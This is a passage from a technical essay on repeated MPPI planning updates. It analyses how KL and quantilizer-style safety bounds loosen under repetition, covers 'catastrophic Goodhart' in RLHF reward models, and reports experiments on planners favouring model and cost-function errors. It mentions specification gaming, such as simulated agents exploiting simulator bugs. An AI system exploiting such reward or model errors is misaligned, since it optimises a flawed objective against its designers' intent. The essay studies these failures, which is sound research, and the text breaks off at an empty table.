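It makes little difference whether a controller updates more often within each step or runs more steps per second. With r = 0.9, two updates at 40 Hz leave a lag of 4.3δ. One update at 80 Hz, where the optimum moves half as far between steps, leaves 4.5δ. (This assumes the same r at both rates.)

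A cold start instead discards the plan and begins each step from a fixed value. If the optimum is a distance D from that value, K updates leave an error of r^K D. Warm starting gives the smaller error when δ/(1 − r^K) is less than D. For K = 1, D must exceed 2δ when r = 0.5 and 10δ when r = 0.9. A cold start is therefore better only when the optimum moves so much between steps that the old plan is no longer a useful starting point. A cold start also limits the number of updates that contribute to each action to K.

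The lag can make a warm-started controller look softer than it is. The lag keeps the plan near where the optimum recently was, which may be far from the base distribution, and it disappears when the problem stops changing. If the robot stands still in a static scene, δ is zero, and with r = 0.9 and one update per step at 40 Hz, the plan closes 99% of the remaining distance to the optimum in 1.1 seconds. The plan can converge in the same way on an optimum created by an error in the cost function, if that error stays in one place.

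### Carrying the noise width as well

The driving controller of Williams and colleagues carries over only the mean of its sampling distribution. TD-MPC2 also carries over only the mean and resets its noise width at every control step.

The cross-entropy method is a related planner that refits both the mean and the covariance of its Gaussian to the lowest-cost samples, weighting them equally. In the framework of Wagener and colleagues, the shift operator moves all of a Gaussian's parameters forward, so such a planner also carries its covariance to the next control step. Only the new last slot needs a covariance filled in, either a default or a copy of the previous slot's. Jordana and colleagues credit Stulp and Sigaud (2012) and Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022) with showing how to combine covariance adaptation with MPPI.

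Carrying the covariance can make a planner slow to react. Suppose hσ² = λ at the start and, after each update, the controller sets the noise variance to that of the tilted distribution, with no lower limit. As in the earlier calculation for exact tilting, the n-th update then multiplies the distance to the optimum by n/(n + 1). If the optimum drifts by δ per step, the error after n steps is nδ/2. After 100 steps, it is 50δ and still growing, whereas constant noise would have held it at δ. A planner that carries its covariance needs a lower limit on the variance or some way to increase it again.

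### The samples around zero input

Fewer than 12 of the driving controller's 1,200 samples are reset samples around zero input. When the plan is good, they do almost nothing to pull it back towards zero or keep it from drifting.

Suppose the plan for a single control is at the optimum, 3σ from zero, with hσ² = λ and weights that depend only on cost. If 1% of the samples come from around zero, they receive about 0.1% of the weight and move the plan by 0.002σ. In a plan with many such controls, these samples would receive a far smaller share of the weight.

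The 1% of samples drawn around zero input dominate the update when the old plan becomes much worse than doing nothing. If all the samples within each group cost about the same, the 1% receive half the weight once they are cheaper by λ log 99, or about 4.6λ, which is a cost difference of 57 at the driving controller's λ of 12.5. After a bad enough bump, one update can bring the plan most of the way back to zero input and undo the previous 100 updates. This reset is triggered by high predicted cost rather than distance from zero, so it will not correct a plan that has moved far from zero because the cost function wrongly rewards it.

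### The warm start as online learning

Online learning is the study of algorithms that make a decision, see how well it did, and then face a slightly different problem. Wagener and colleagues show that model predictive control fits this pattern. Each control step is a round, the decision is the shifted plan, and the loss is the planning objective at the new state.

They derive MPPI from an algorithm called dynamic mirror descent. Each round has two parts. The algorithm first chooses a new plan m that makes the linearized loss small without moving far from the shifted plan U. It then applies the shift operator. For MPPI, the loss is the free energy divided by λ, and the penalty on movement is the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance. The first part therefore minimizes

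(1/λ) ∇F(U)ᵀm + ½ (m − U)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m − U).

The solution is m = U − (1/λ)Σ∇F(U), which is the usual update.

The standard measure of success for a changing problem is dynamic regret. It adds up, over all rounds, the loss of the shifted plan minus the lowest loss that any plan could have had in that round. Wagener and colleagues cite a bound by Hall and Willett (2013), in which the regret grows with the sum of

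‖U\*(t+1) − Φ(U\*(t))‖,

where U\*(t) is the best plan at step t and Φ is the shift. Each term is the movement δ of the tracking recursion, now for a plan of any length. In the quadratic example, the shifted plan is δ/(1 − r^K) from the optimum at the start of each round. If δ stays the same, so does the loss per round, and the total regret grows in proportion to time.

Hall and Willett work in online convex programming, which assumes convex losses. The free energy can have several local minima when there are obstacles, and then a bound of this kind doesn't apply. Wagener and colleagues caution that although low regret means the plans are consistent with the planning objective, the machine may still perform badly if the horizon is too short or the model is inaccurate.

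The same framework adds a step size η, which is 1 in the original MPPI. Carrying the plan forward also carries its sampling error forward, so a smaller step can help. Suppose each weighted average has an error with standard deviation s. With r = 0.5 and one update per control step, the plan's accumulated error has standard deviation 1.15s. Reducing η to 0.6 lowers this to 0.84s but raises the lag behind a drifting optimum from δ to 2.33δ.

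Wagener and colleagues found that a smaller step size η could either hurt or help on the one-fifth-scale car. With 1,920 samples and a target speed of 9 m/s, reducing η from 1 to 0.6 raised the average lap time from 31.8 to 32.8 seconds. With only 64 samples and a target of 11 m/s, the same reduction shortened laps from 31.1 to 30.3 seconds. In those 64-sample trials, the car drove smoothly at η = 0.6, but at η = 1 it often wobbled, turned around at one point, and crashed in one trial. At η = 0.6, the warm start let the controller average over several control steps, so it could manage with few samples in each.

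### Stability of the running controller

Improving the plan for one fixed state doesn't guarantee closed-loop stability, meaning that the machine stays under control when the controller runs for a long time. Honda's survey lists closed-loop stability as a major open problem. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) answers the question for linear systems with quadratic costs, Gaussian disturbances and no constraints.

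For such systems, the best controller is known to be the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. Yoon and Kim choose the terminal cost so that the first control of an optimal plan equals the LQR control, whatever the horizon. They can then treat MPPI as LQR plus an error and ask how large an error the control loop can tolerate.

The error has two parts. One comes from using a limited number of samples, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The other remains with infinitely many samples. With the cost written as UᵀDU plus lower-order terms, it is the first control of

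(I + 2ΣD/λ)⁻¹ (U − U\*),

where U is the carried plan and U\* the optimum for the current state. This is the same contraction that Yi and colleagues found for repeated updates. If the carried plan is already optimal, this part of the error is zero. Yoon and Kim also point out that narrowing the noise does not remove it, because a controller that samples close to its old plan stays close to its old plan. It disappears for every carried plan only as λ goes to zero.

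Their main theorem is that, with enough samples and a low enough temperature, the expected size of the state falls exponentially to a floor. The floor is the sum of three terms, which come from the disturbances, the error of MPPI, and the small chance that the samples in a given step are unusually bad. The result covers a finite time and holds for runs that stay within a bounded region, and the designer can make staying there as likely as desired. Given unlimited time, Gaussian disturbances would push the state out of the region under any controller.

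The proof's only assumption about the warm start is that the controller shifts its plan and clips it to a bounded set. It allows the carried plan to be anywhere in that set, so the bound is no better after 1,000 control steps than after one, and the floor is higher than it needs to be. With exact expectations, no disturbances, a linear refill rule and no clipping, the state and the carried plan together follow a linear rule without a constant term. If that loop is stable, the state, the carried plan and the error all go to zero.

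Yoon and Kim tested the theory in simulation on a point mass with a position and a velocity, using a horizon of ten steps and λ = 1. They calculate that 153 samples are enough for stability. With 10 or 20 samples the system was unstable, and with 50 the state hardly decayed. With 200 or more the state decayed steadily, but much more slowly than under LQR, even with 10,000. In one run with 500 samples, the effective sample size averaged about 1.5, so each update was close to picking the single best sample. The state still converged in that run.

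These runs support the general picture better than they support the theorem. The theorem's condition limits how much the temperature error may grow with the state. The left side of this condition must be 0.5 or less, but our calculation from the published matrices gives at least 2.4 at λ = 1. The condition could hold only at a temperature below about 0.13. The simulated controller was stable anyway, which suggests that the condition is much stricter than necessary.

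Neither the regret bound nor the stability theorem limits how far the plan moves from a base distribution. Regret measures the gap between the plan and the optimum of the planning objective, so a controller with low regret optimizes that objective hard, whether or not the objective is right. The stability theorem is likewise about closeness to LQR, and it cannot cover cases where an error in the cost function creates a narrow false optimum, because a quadratic cost has only one minimum.

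More general stability results have followed. Yoon and Kim's companion paper, *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), extends their approach to nonlinear systems. Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, allow costs that are neither convex nor smooth, provided the controls are bounded and the best plan is unique. They prove practical recurrence, which is weaker than exponential decay and means roughly that the state keeps returning to a region around the target.

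Their controller draws its samples from a prior that the user chooses, such as a uniform distribution over all allowed controls. In effect, it tilts a fixed base once at every control step, so the tilts don't accumulate across steps. This requires a large number of samples. Their bound on the distance to the optimum grows as the prior becomes less likely to put a sample near the best plan, and a uniform prior over a long plan is very unlikely to do so. The simpler form of their sampling bound also requires the number of samples N to grow in proportion to exp(C²/λ²), where C is an upper limit on the cost. If C is five times the temperature λ, this factor is about 70 billion.

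## What happens to KL and quantilizer bounds under repetition

The safety argument for mild optimizers is that an optimizer that stays close to its base distribution shouldn't do much more harm than the base, so if the base rarely does harm, neither should the optimizer. For repeated MPPI, the strength of this argument depends on how we measure closeness. A bound on the ratio of the optimizer's density to the base density gives the strongest guarantee, but this ratio becomes unbounded the first time the controller re-centres its Gaussian. The KL divergence stays finite, but it can grow with the square of the number of updates.

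The calculations below use α = 1 and exact expectations unless they say otherwise.

### The quantilizer guarantee

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to maximizing a utility function. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q, where q is a number between 0 and 1, not a density. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests human behaviour as the base, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to take it. The utility function then steers the agent towards good outcomes, while the base discourages bizarre ways of reaching them.

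The guarantee covers harm that the utility function leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden harm of action a, which is never negative, and p(a) its base probability. A quantilizer gives most actions a probability of zero and scales up the rest by a factor of at most 1/q. Therefore

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = E_base[c] / q.

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times the expected harm of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

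The proof fails if the hidden effects can also be good. Suppose the base picks equally between two actions with hidden effects of +100 and −100. The base's average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer may keep only the bad action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to hidden effects with an upper limit, but the guarantee weakens as that limit rises. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only copying the base has a guarantee.

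Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the reward given to the agent differed from the intended one. The quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize the given reward in all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one. In video pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This is consistent with the theory, which bounds the losses from hidden effects but doesn't guarantee a gain.

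Repeating a q-quantilizer for k rounds, with each round's output as the next round's base, weakens its guarantee by raising the factor from 1/q to 1/qᵏ. For example, two rounds with q = 0.1 give the best hundredth of the original base, so the factor is 100.

### The same bound for exponential tilts

An exponential tilt has a similar guarantee if the cost has a limited range. Suppose every control sequence costs between S_min and S_min + R. The tilt multiplies the base density by exp(−S/λ)/η. The numerator is at most exp(−S_min/λ), and the normalizer η is at least exp(−(S_min + R)/λ). So the density rises by a factor of at most

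exp(R/λ),

and so does the expected harm. In this respect the tilt is as safe as a quantilizer with q = exp(−R/λ). As k exact tilts multiply the base by exp(−kS/λ), the factor after k of them is at most exp(kR/λ).

This bound is often far too pessimistic. The largest factor by which one tilt raises the density is exactly

exp((F − S_min)/λ),

where F is the free energy. In the three-sample example from the first section, with costs of 1, 2 and 4 and λ = 1, the range R is 3 and the general bound is 20. The exact factor is 2.1. After six tilts the general bound is 66 million, but the true factor cannot exceed 3, because each sample started with a third of the probability.

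The difference matters when the cost includes a collision penalty. With a penalty of 10,000 and the driving controller's λ of 12.5, exp(R/λ) is e⁸⁰⁰. But if half the base distribution avoids collisions at a cost within λ of the minimum, the exact factor is at most 2e, or about 5.4, however large the penalty.

The exact factor can also be finite when the cost has no upper limit. For a quadratic cost with hσ² = λ and an optimum 3σ from the centre of the base, this factor is 13 after one exact tilt and about 200 after ten. A controller that drew its control sequences from the tilted distribution would therefore keep a quantilizer-style guarantee after several repetitions.

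### What re-centring does to the density ratio

MPPI replaces the tilted distribution with a Gaussian of the original width. If the base is N(0, σ²) and the update moves the mean to m, the log of the density ratio at a control value v is

(mv − m²/2) / σ².

This ratio grows without limit as v moves away from zero in the direction of m. The first update that moves the plan, even slightly, therefore rules out a quantilizer-style guarantee with any finite factor.

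The ratio is large only in regions that the base rarely reaches. After a shift of one standard deviation, it exceeds 10 beyond 2.8σ and 1,000 beyond 7.4σ, where the base has less than 10⁻¹³ of its probability. The missing bound therefore matters only if harm in these regions is severe enough to count despite its rarity. The next table shows the factor by which expected harm grows for three harm functions, with v in units of σ.

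| Hidden harm | Mean moves by 1σ | Mean moves by 6σ |
|---|---|---|
| v² | 2 | 37 |
| exp(v²/4) | 1.6 | 66 million |
| exp(0.45v²) | 90 | about 10⁷⁰ |

All three have a finite average under the base. As the coefficient in the last row rises from 0.45 towards 0.5, the factor for a single 1σ shift grows without bound.

Actuator limits make the bound finite again, at least in theory. Williams and colleagues clamp every sampled input to the range the car can execute, so an input beyond a limit has the same effect as one at the limit. If the limits are at ±2σ, the base distribution puts 2.3% of its inputs at the upper limit. No shift can raise this share above 100%, so the factor for a single control never exceeds 44, however many updates are made. But the factors multiply across controls, so the bound for a plan with 200 controls is about 10³²⁸.

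### How KL grows with repeated updates

The KL divergence between the old and new Gaussians is ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, as in the first section, so √(2 KL) is the length of the shift Δ in units of the sampling noise.

Distances obey the triangle inequality, which limits the total KL. If each update uses at most κ nats, it moves the plan by at most √(2κ). After k updates the plan is at most k√(2κ) from its starting point, so its KL divergence from the original base is at most

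k²κ.

The total reaches this limit when every update moves the plan by the same amount in the same direction. Adding up the KL of the individual updates would give only kκ, which understates the total.

To see the full effect, suppose the cost falls linearly as a control increases, with a slope of λ/σ, so that each update moves the mean by σ. Tilting a Gaussian by a linear cost shifts it without changing its width, so the Gaussian refit is exact here. The table tracks the probability of a control more than 4σ above the original mean, which could represent a violent steering command that the base almost never produces.

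| Updates | KL from the original base | Sum of KL over the updates | Probability beyond 4σ | Cauchy–Schwarz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0056 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0093 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 17 |
| 6 | 18 | 3 | 0.98 | 370,000 |

One update makes the violent command about 40 times more likely, but it is still drawn only about once in 700 samples. After six updates, it is drawn almost every time.

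The last column is a guarantee that one could calculate without knowing where the dangerous region is. Let p₀ be its probability under the base, and s the distance that the mean has moved, in standard deviations. The new probability of the region is the base average of the density ratio, counting only the region itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√p₀ · exp(s²/2).

The second factor equals exp(KL). By the fourth update the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains a probability. The same inequality limits expected harm to exp(KL) · √(E_base[c²]), but only if the average squared harm under the base is finite, and it is infinite for the last two harm functions in the previous table.

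A sharper bound holds for shifted Gaussians. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from hypothesis testing, implies that among events equally rare under the base, the one whose probability rises most is the region beyond some threshold in the direction of the shift. So if an event is as rare under the base as a draw more than z standard deviations above the mean, its new probability is at most Φ(s − z) for a plan of any length, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The region beyond 4σ is this worst case, so the table's fourth column is also the best possible bound for any event of that rarity.

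The guarantee is useful as long as s stays well below z. An event with a probability of one in a billion has z = 6. After one 1σ update, its probability is still at most 3 in 10 million, but after six it could be as high as one half.

A quantilizer with the same KL as one MPPI update performs somewhat worse but protects better against extreme controls. Its divergence from the base is log(1/q), so 0.5 nats corresponds to q = 0.61. On the linear cost, the quantilizer raises the average control by 0.63σ, whereas one MPPI update raises it by σ. But the quantilizer raises the probability of exceeding 4σ only from 0.00003 to 0.00005.

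### Updates that don't line up

The total KL grows as k² only while the cost keeps sloping steadily in the same direction. For the same quadratic cost, with hσ² = λ and an optimum 3σ away, the first update moves the plan 1.5σ, which is a KL of 1.1 nats, so the bound for six updates is 40 nats. But each step is half as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds 4.5 nats. If the steps have the same length but go in unrelated directions, as steps driven by sampling noise would in a long plan, the total grows only in proportion to k.

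Warm starting can create the long slope. In the previous section's example of a model that overrates full throttle, each update moves the control by only 0.02σ, a KL of 0.0002 nats. After the driving controller's 100 updates per control, the control has moved 2σ and the total KL is 2 nats. If the controller fills the last slot by copying its neighbour, the total reaches about 1,150 nats after a minute.

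The KL of the latest update can fall as the total rises. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* penalizes the divergence from the current sampling distribution and treats that distribution as something to optimize too. In the quadratic example, the tilt's divergence from the current base drops from 1.2 nats at the first update to 0.1 when the plan has converged, while the divergence from the original base rises to 4.5 nats. Someone who logged only the per-update values would think the controller was becoming milder.

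### Many actions in a row

Even if a controller never moves its base, the KL divergences of its successive actions add up, so 40 control steps (one second at 40 Hz) at 0.5 nats each come to 20 nats for the whole sequence. Density ratios multiply, so if each action is at most twice as likely as under the base, a sequence of 40 actions can be up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely.

If each action does separate harm and doesn't affect later ones, the total still at most doubles. But some accidents need a long run of similar actions. Suppose a car leaves the road only if 40 steering commands in a row pull to the left. A base that chooses left and right with equal probability does this about once in a trillion attempts, while a controller that doubles the probability of left at each step does it every time. MIRI notes Taylor's similar finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in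 repeated games.

The full correction term stops repeated updates from compounding within one plan, but it does not limit the cumulative effect of a long series of executed actions.

### The machine executes one plan

All of these bounds compare two distributions, but MPPI sends the motors a single control, the mean. A continuous base distribution gives any single value zero probability, so the density ratio and the KL divergence are both infinite, even after one update at a high temperature. Carey makes the same point about optimizers in general, noting that a strategy that always picks the same action from a continuum has no guarantee, even if it chooses that action by balancing reward against similarity to human demonstrations.

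One answer is to include actuator noise, which Williams and colleagues assume has the same covariance Σ as the sampling noise. The result is only as accurate as that assumption. Suppose the real servo error has a standard deviation of only σ/10, and the base distribution describes the same servos receiving a command of zero. Shifting the command by σ then moves the mean by ten standard deviations of the servo error, and the KL divergence is 50 nats instead of the 0.5 nats calculated from the sampling noise.

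The designer could instead keep σ as the width of the base and use the narrow servo error only for the executed control. The divergence is then 2.3 nats, of which 1.8 come from the difference in width and would be there if the plan had not moved at all. This choice also makes the density ratio finite again, because the narrow Gaussian's tails vanish faster than the base's. If the servo error has standard deviation ω, the largest ratio is

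(σ/ω) · exp( m² / (2(σ² − ω²)) ).

For ω = σ/10, this is 17 after a shift of σ and about 790 million after a shift of 6σ. So a controller with precise actuators can have a quantilizer-style guarantee relative to a wider base, but repetition soon makes that guarantee too loose to be useful.

For some kinds of harm, the mean is also no worse than the distribution it came from. If the harm c is convex, like energy use that grows with the square of the control, Jensen's inequality gives

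c(E_tilt[V]) ≤ E_tilt[c(V)] ≤ exp(R/λ) · E_base[c].

The tilt's guarantee then also applies to the executed plan, even without actuator noise, but only for the first update. The second tilt starts from a Gaussian around the new plan. The first guarantee doesn't limit the average harm over that Gaussian, which can be much higher than the harm of the plan at its centre.

The harm from collisions is not convex. In the earlier example of an obstacle with a gap on either side, the fully corrected update points the plan straight at the obstacle, even though the tilted distribution puts no probability on plans that hit it. The guarantee therefore fails for the executed plan, although it holds for the tilted distribution.

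Executing a sample avoids the problem. The best of N draws from a fixed base has at most N times the base density at any point, so the expected harm with 1,200 samples is at most 1,200 times that of the base. This bound holds for every cost function and is the same as that of a quantilizer with q = 1/1,200. It no longer holds if the planner re-centres between rounds, because the second round's factor of N is relative to the new Gaussian rather than the original base.

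### Is zero input a safe base?

A quantilizer's guarantee limits its harm to a multiple of the harm its base does, so the quantilizer is safe only if the base is. Taylor's example of a base is human behaviour, which people have some reason to trust. The usual MPPI base is random noise around zero input, and whether that is safe depends on the machine. A robot arm that receives zero-velocity commands stays roughly where it is, but a hovering drone with no thrust falls, and a car that enters a bend with its wheels straight leaves the road. If the base crashes half the time, a guarantee of at most twice the harm allows the controller to crash every time.

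Distance from this base is also a poor measure of danger. The noise is independent at each time step, so a sustained deviation is very improbable. Holding a car's steering at 1σ for 100 steps, perhaps to follow a long bend, is 50 nats from the base. A single 5σ jerk is only 12.5 nats away, so a 20-nat limit would allow it while ruling out the steering needed for the bend.

Designers can choose a better base. Williams and colleagues note that the base usually describes the uncontrolled machine, but their derivation allows a Gaussian around any nominal sequence of controls. That sequence could come from a cautious controller that engineers have already tested, and the KL penalty would then measure departures from that controller's behaviour. To use Carey's version of the guarantee, the designer would have to establish that the average hidden loss under the base is below some known amount.

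None of this helps if the base then follows the plan. After one update at α = 1, the base is the controller's last plan, which nobody has tested. Even if the original base is excellent, the guarantee relative to it depends on the total distance travelled across all updates.

A moving base is reasonable in one respect, because the KL penalty may serve a different purpose. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that many reinforcement learning algorithms limit the KL divergence from the policy that collected the latest data, because their estimates are reliable only near that policy. They can safely move the limit when they collect new data. MPPI's penalty for departing from the last plan can similarly be read as a way to keep each update smooth and the sampling accurate. MPPI draws new samples for each update, so it makes sense for the base to move with them.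 But new samples don't correct an error in the cost function or the model, which stays the same from one update to the next.

### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a trustworthy base and a small total KL divergence from it are enough in reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a language model to maximize a reward learned from human judgements, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. The learned reward equals the true value of an answer plus some error.

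Their answer depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Their first theorem shows that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, the average reward can be made arbitrarily high within any KL limit above zero.

The proof takes all outcomes with a reward above some high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

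(c/t) · log(1/P(t)),

where P(t) is the base probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the base probability of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, and take c = 100 and t = one million. Rewards above a million then occur once in 10,000 draws instead of once in 10¹⁸. The average reward rises by about 150, while the KL divergence from the base distribution is only 0.003 nats. With a Gaussian reward, the average could rise by at most 0.08 standard deviations for the same KL divergence.

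The KL divergence allows this because it averages the log of the density ratio over the new distribution, so a ratio of 10¹⁴ that applies once in 10,000 draws adds very little. A quantilizer could not do this because it limits the ratio itself. Its guarantee requires the average harm under the base distribution to be finite, but places no condition on the tail.

Kwa and colleagues study a setting where the true value is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed. Policies close to the base policy can then have a huge average reward but a true value no better than the base policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. By "catastrophic" they mean that the optimization achieves nothing, not that it ends in disaster.

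The result extends beyond KL. Kwa and colleagues also analyse an agent that picks at random among actions with a reward above a threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q falls as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy enough tail, the average true value returns to the base's level as the threshold goes to infinity. If the independent error's tail instead falls off as fast as a Gaussian's, the average true value grows without limit, provided the true value itself has no upper limit.

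Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, the true value is a standard Gaussian. The error is a wider Gaussian when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high rewards then nearly always come from mediocre actions with a large error, so selecting for such rewards brings the average true value back to zero, where it started.

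Kwa and colleagues also measured the rewards of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They ran an automated search for high-reward text, but a policy that used the best text found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward while being 13 nats from the original model. The search could not cover every possible text. They think errors in practice probably depend on the true value, which would explain why Gao and colleagues found that too much optimization lowers true performance even though the tails look light.

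### What heavy tails mean for MPPI

Most MPPI costs cannot fall below zero. The negative cost, which serves as the reward, therefore has an upper limit, and no control sequence can receive unlimited weight. Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward as one way to prevent their result.

Some planners do use a reward without an obvious limit, such as distance covered or a learned estimate of future return. If that reward is heavy-tailed under the base, the average of exp(−S/λ) is infinite at every temperature and the exact tilt does not exist. A controller with finitely many samples would still produce an update, but the most extreme sample would mostly determine it. Clipping the reward avoids this but can remove differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose clipped reward would no longer reflect the size of very large gains or losses. A clipped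 collision cost might likewise be the same for a scrape and a serious crash.

A bounded cost doesn't bound the hidden harm. By the first theorem, if the harm is heavy-tailed under the base, a KL limit alone doesn't limit its average. MPPI selects for low cost, not harm, so it moves towards extreme harm only where the two coincide, which a faulty simulator can cause. Carey cites simulated creatures that learned to swim and walk by exploiting errors in the collision model and numerical integration, which gave them free energy. If such an error appears only at extreme commands, the sequences with the lowest predicted cost may also be the most dangerous for a real machine.

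MPPI's fixed Gaussian shape gives some protection that a KL limit alone does not. With 0.5 nats, an arbitrary distribution could raise the probability of the 4σ event from 0.00003 to 0.07 by moving only a little of its mass there. A Gaussian that keeps its width has to move as a whole, so the same 0.5 nats raise the probability only to 0.0013. This helps when the worst possible harm has a known size. It doesn't help when the harm is unbounded, such as exp(0.45v²), or after six updates on a long slope, when almost all of the Gaussian is already beyond 4σ.

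## What experiments show about planning harder

More updates usually lower the cost a planner predicts. Whether the machine then performs better depends on how accurate the model and cost function are for the plans those updates produce. With an accurate model, extra updates have helped, but the gains shrink quickly. With learned models, performance has sometimes stopped improving after a few updates while the predicted cost kept falling. Few of these experiments used plain MPPI, though, and some planners failed because they hadn't searched well enough.

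### More updates with a known model

*Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* directly tests repeated updates. A simulated car moving at constant speed must reach a target in a cluttered area, and the planner controls only how sharply the car turns. The planner looks 20 steps ahead, draws 1,024 samples per update and uses the exact dynamics.

| Planner | Average cost | Runtime (seconds) |
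|---|---|---|
| MPPI, 1 update | 26.14 | 16.8 |
| Log-MPPI | 24.3 | 17.1 |
| MPPI, 5 updates | 23.98 | 34.4 |
| MPPI, 10 updates | 23.85 | 47.8 |

Going from one update to five cut the cost by 8%, and going from five to ten cut it by another 0.5%. Log-MPPI changes the noise distribution instead of repeating the update, and it achieved 80% of the total improvement with almost no extra runtime.

The figures are averages over three random seeds with no stated spread, so the difference between five and ten updates could be chance. Ten updates also use ten times as many samples as one. Without a run that uses 10,240 samples in a single update, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from repetition rather than extra sampling.

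In the paper's other test, the point mass from the section on convergence speed, the planner ran 20,000 updates on one ten-step plan. The test measured the remaining gap to an optimum found by a standard solver. Repeated MPPI closed this gap faster than a method that estimates the slope from small changes in the controls, though that method used a single fixed step size and might have done better with more tuning. A controller running at 40 Hz with one update per control step would need more than eight minutes for 20,000 updates, so these runs are evidence about where the updates converge but not about how close a controller gets to the optimum while running.

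### Two ways of weighting samples on the dirt track

The largest experiment on real hardware compared weighting rules. Williams and colleagues drove their one-fifth-scale car with MPPI and with a version of the cross-entropy method that averages the best 20% of samples equally, keeping everything else the same, including the cost function and the noise. Both controllers carried the plan forward from one update to the next and looked two seconds ahead, slightly less than in the earlier neural-network experiments, so each command went through 80 updates before the car executed it.

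They tried both methods with two learned models, three target speeds and both directions around the track, which makes 24 combinations. The car completed 100 laps in 17 of them. They stopped the other seven early because the driving was too reckless or unstable. The table gives results with the better model, a neural network.

| Target speed and direction | MPPI success | MPPI lap (seconds) | Cross-entropy success | Cross-entropy lap (seconds) |
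|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 16.98 | 100% | 12.61 |
| 8.5 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 11.78 | 91% | 10.74 |
| 8.5 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 12.16 | 85% | 10.83 |
| 11 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 9.27 | 66% | 8.42 |
| 11 m/s, clockwise | 76% | 10.09 | under 50% | – |

The cross-entropy controller was faster but left the track more often. Williams and colleagues explain that it has to give equal weight to every trajectory in the top fifth, even those that cross the boundary. MPPI can give those trajectories almost no weight.

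It's unclear which controller optimizes harder, because there is no published figure for MPPI in these trials to compare with the other method's. Keeping the best fifth of the samples gives a KL divergence from the full set of log 5, or 1.6 nats, per update. Both methods made the same number of updates, so the results don't show the effect of repeating them.

Williams and colleagues kept the noise width constant for both MPPI and the cross-entropy method, although the cross-entropy method normally refits it. When they let the width adapt, it shrank rapidly around a good trajectory, which could become disastrous a few steps later. They tried several simple ways to widen it again, but none worked well in general.

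### The same planner with a worse model

The direction of travel mattered because the model was less accurate clockwise. At 11 m/s counter-clockwise, the network predicted the car's path well for the full two seconds. Clockwise, it predicted that the car would turn too sharply, but the car actually turned too little. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because their human driver reacted slightly differently in each direction. All the clockwise failures of MPPI with this network looked alike, as expected from a systematic error rather than sampling noise.

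Williams and colleagues' second model, a regression on physics-based features, predicted the dynamics less accurately than the network. With a target speed of 8.5 m/s, MPPI succeeded on 89% of laps with the regression and 100% with the network. In the clockwise direction, successful laps were faster with the regression, at 9.81 seconds compared with 12.16 for the network. This fits a planner that overestimates how fast the car can safely go, but they didn't compare predicted costs with achieved ones.

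They also had to soften the cost function for the real car by making the penalty for leaving the track fall by 10% with each step into the future. A constant penalty worked in simulation with perfect dynamics but failed on the track. A strong bump could push the carried-over plan so far off course that nearly every sample received the full penalty, which destabilized the optimization.

The earlier neural-network experiments were more encouraging. In 2017, Williams and colleagues tested MPPI on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor flying between obstacles. With learned models, the final cost was within 10% of what MPPI achieved with the true dynamics, despite large prediction errors. For the quadrotor, these errors reached about 1.5 metres by the end of the 2.5-second horizon. They attribute the small difference in cost to the short horizon and constant replanning.

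The training procedure probably helped too. Their method alternates between running MPPI and retraining the network on the resulting data, so the next round of data can correct model errors that planning exposes. Two of the three quadrotor networks needed one such round before they could complete the course. On the real track, another 45 laps of data made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the initial half hour of human driving already covered a wide range of manoeuvres.

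MPPI made one update per control step throughout, so these experiments measure its tolerance of model error at a fixed amount of planning.

### When the predicted cost falls and the real cost doesn't

If a model error makes the predicted cost of a control sequence too low, every update affected by the error favours that sequence again. A quadratic example shows the possible effect, again with α = 1, hσ² = λ and exact expectations. The plan starts at zero and the true optimum is at 2σ, but the model error puts the predicted optimum at 3σ. Costs are in units of λ, measured from the minimum of each curve.

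| Updates | Plan | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
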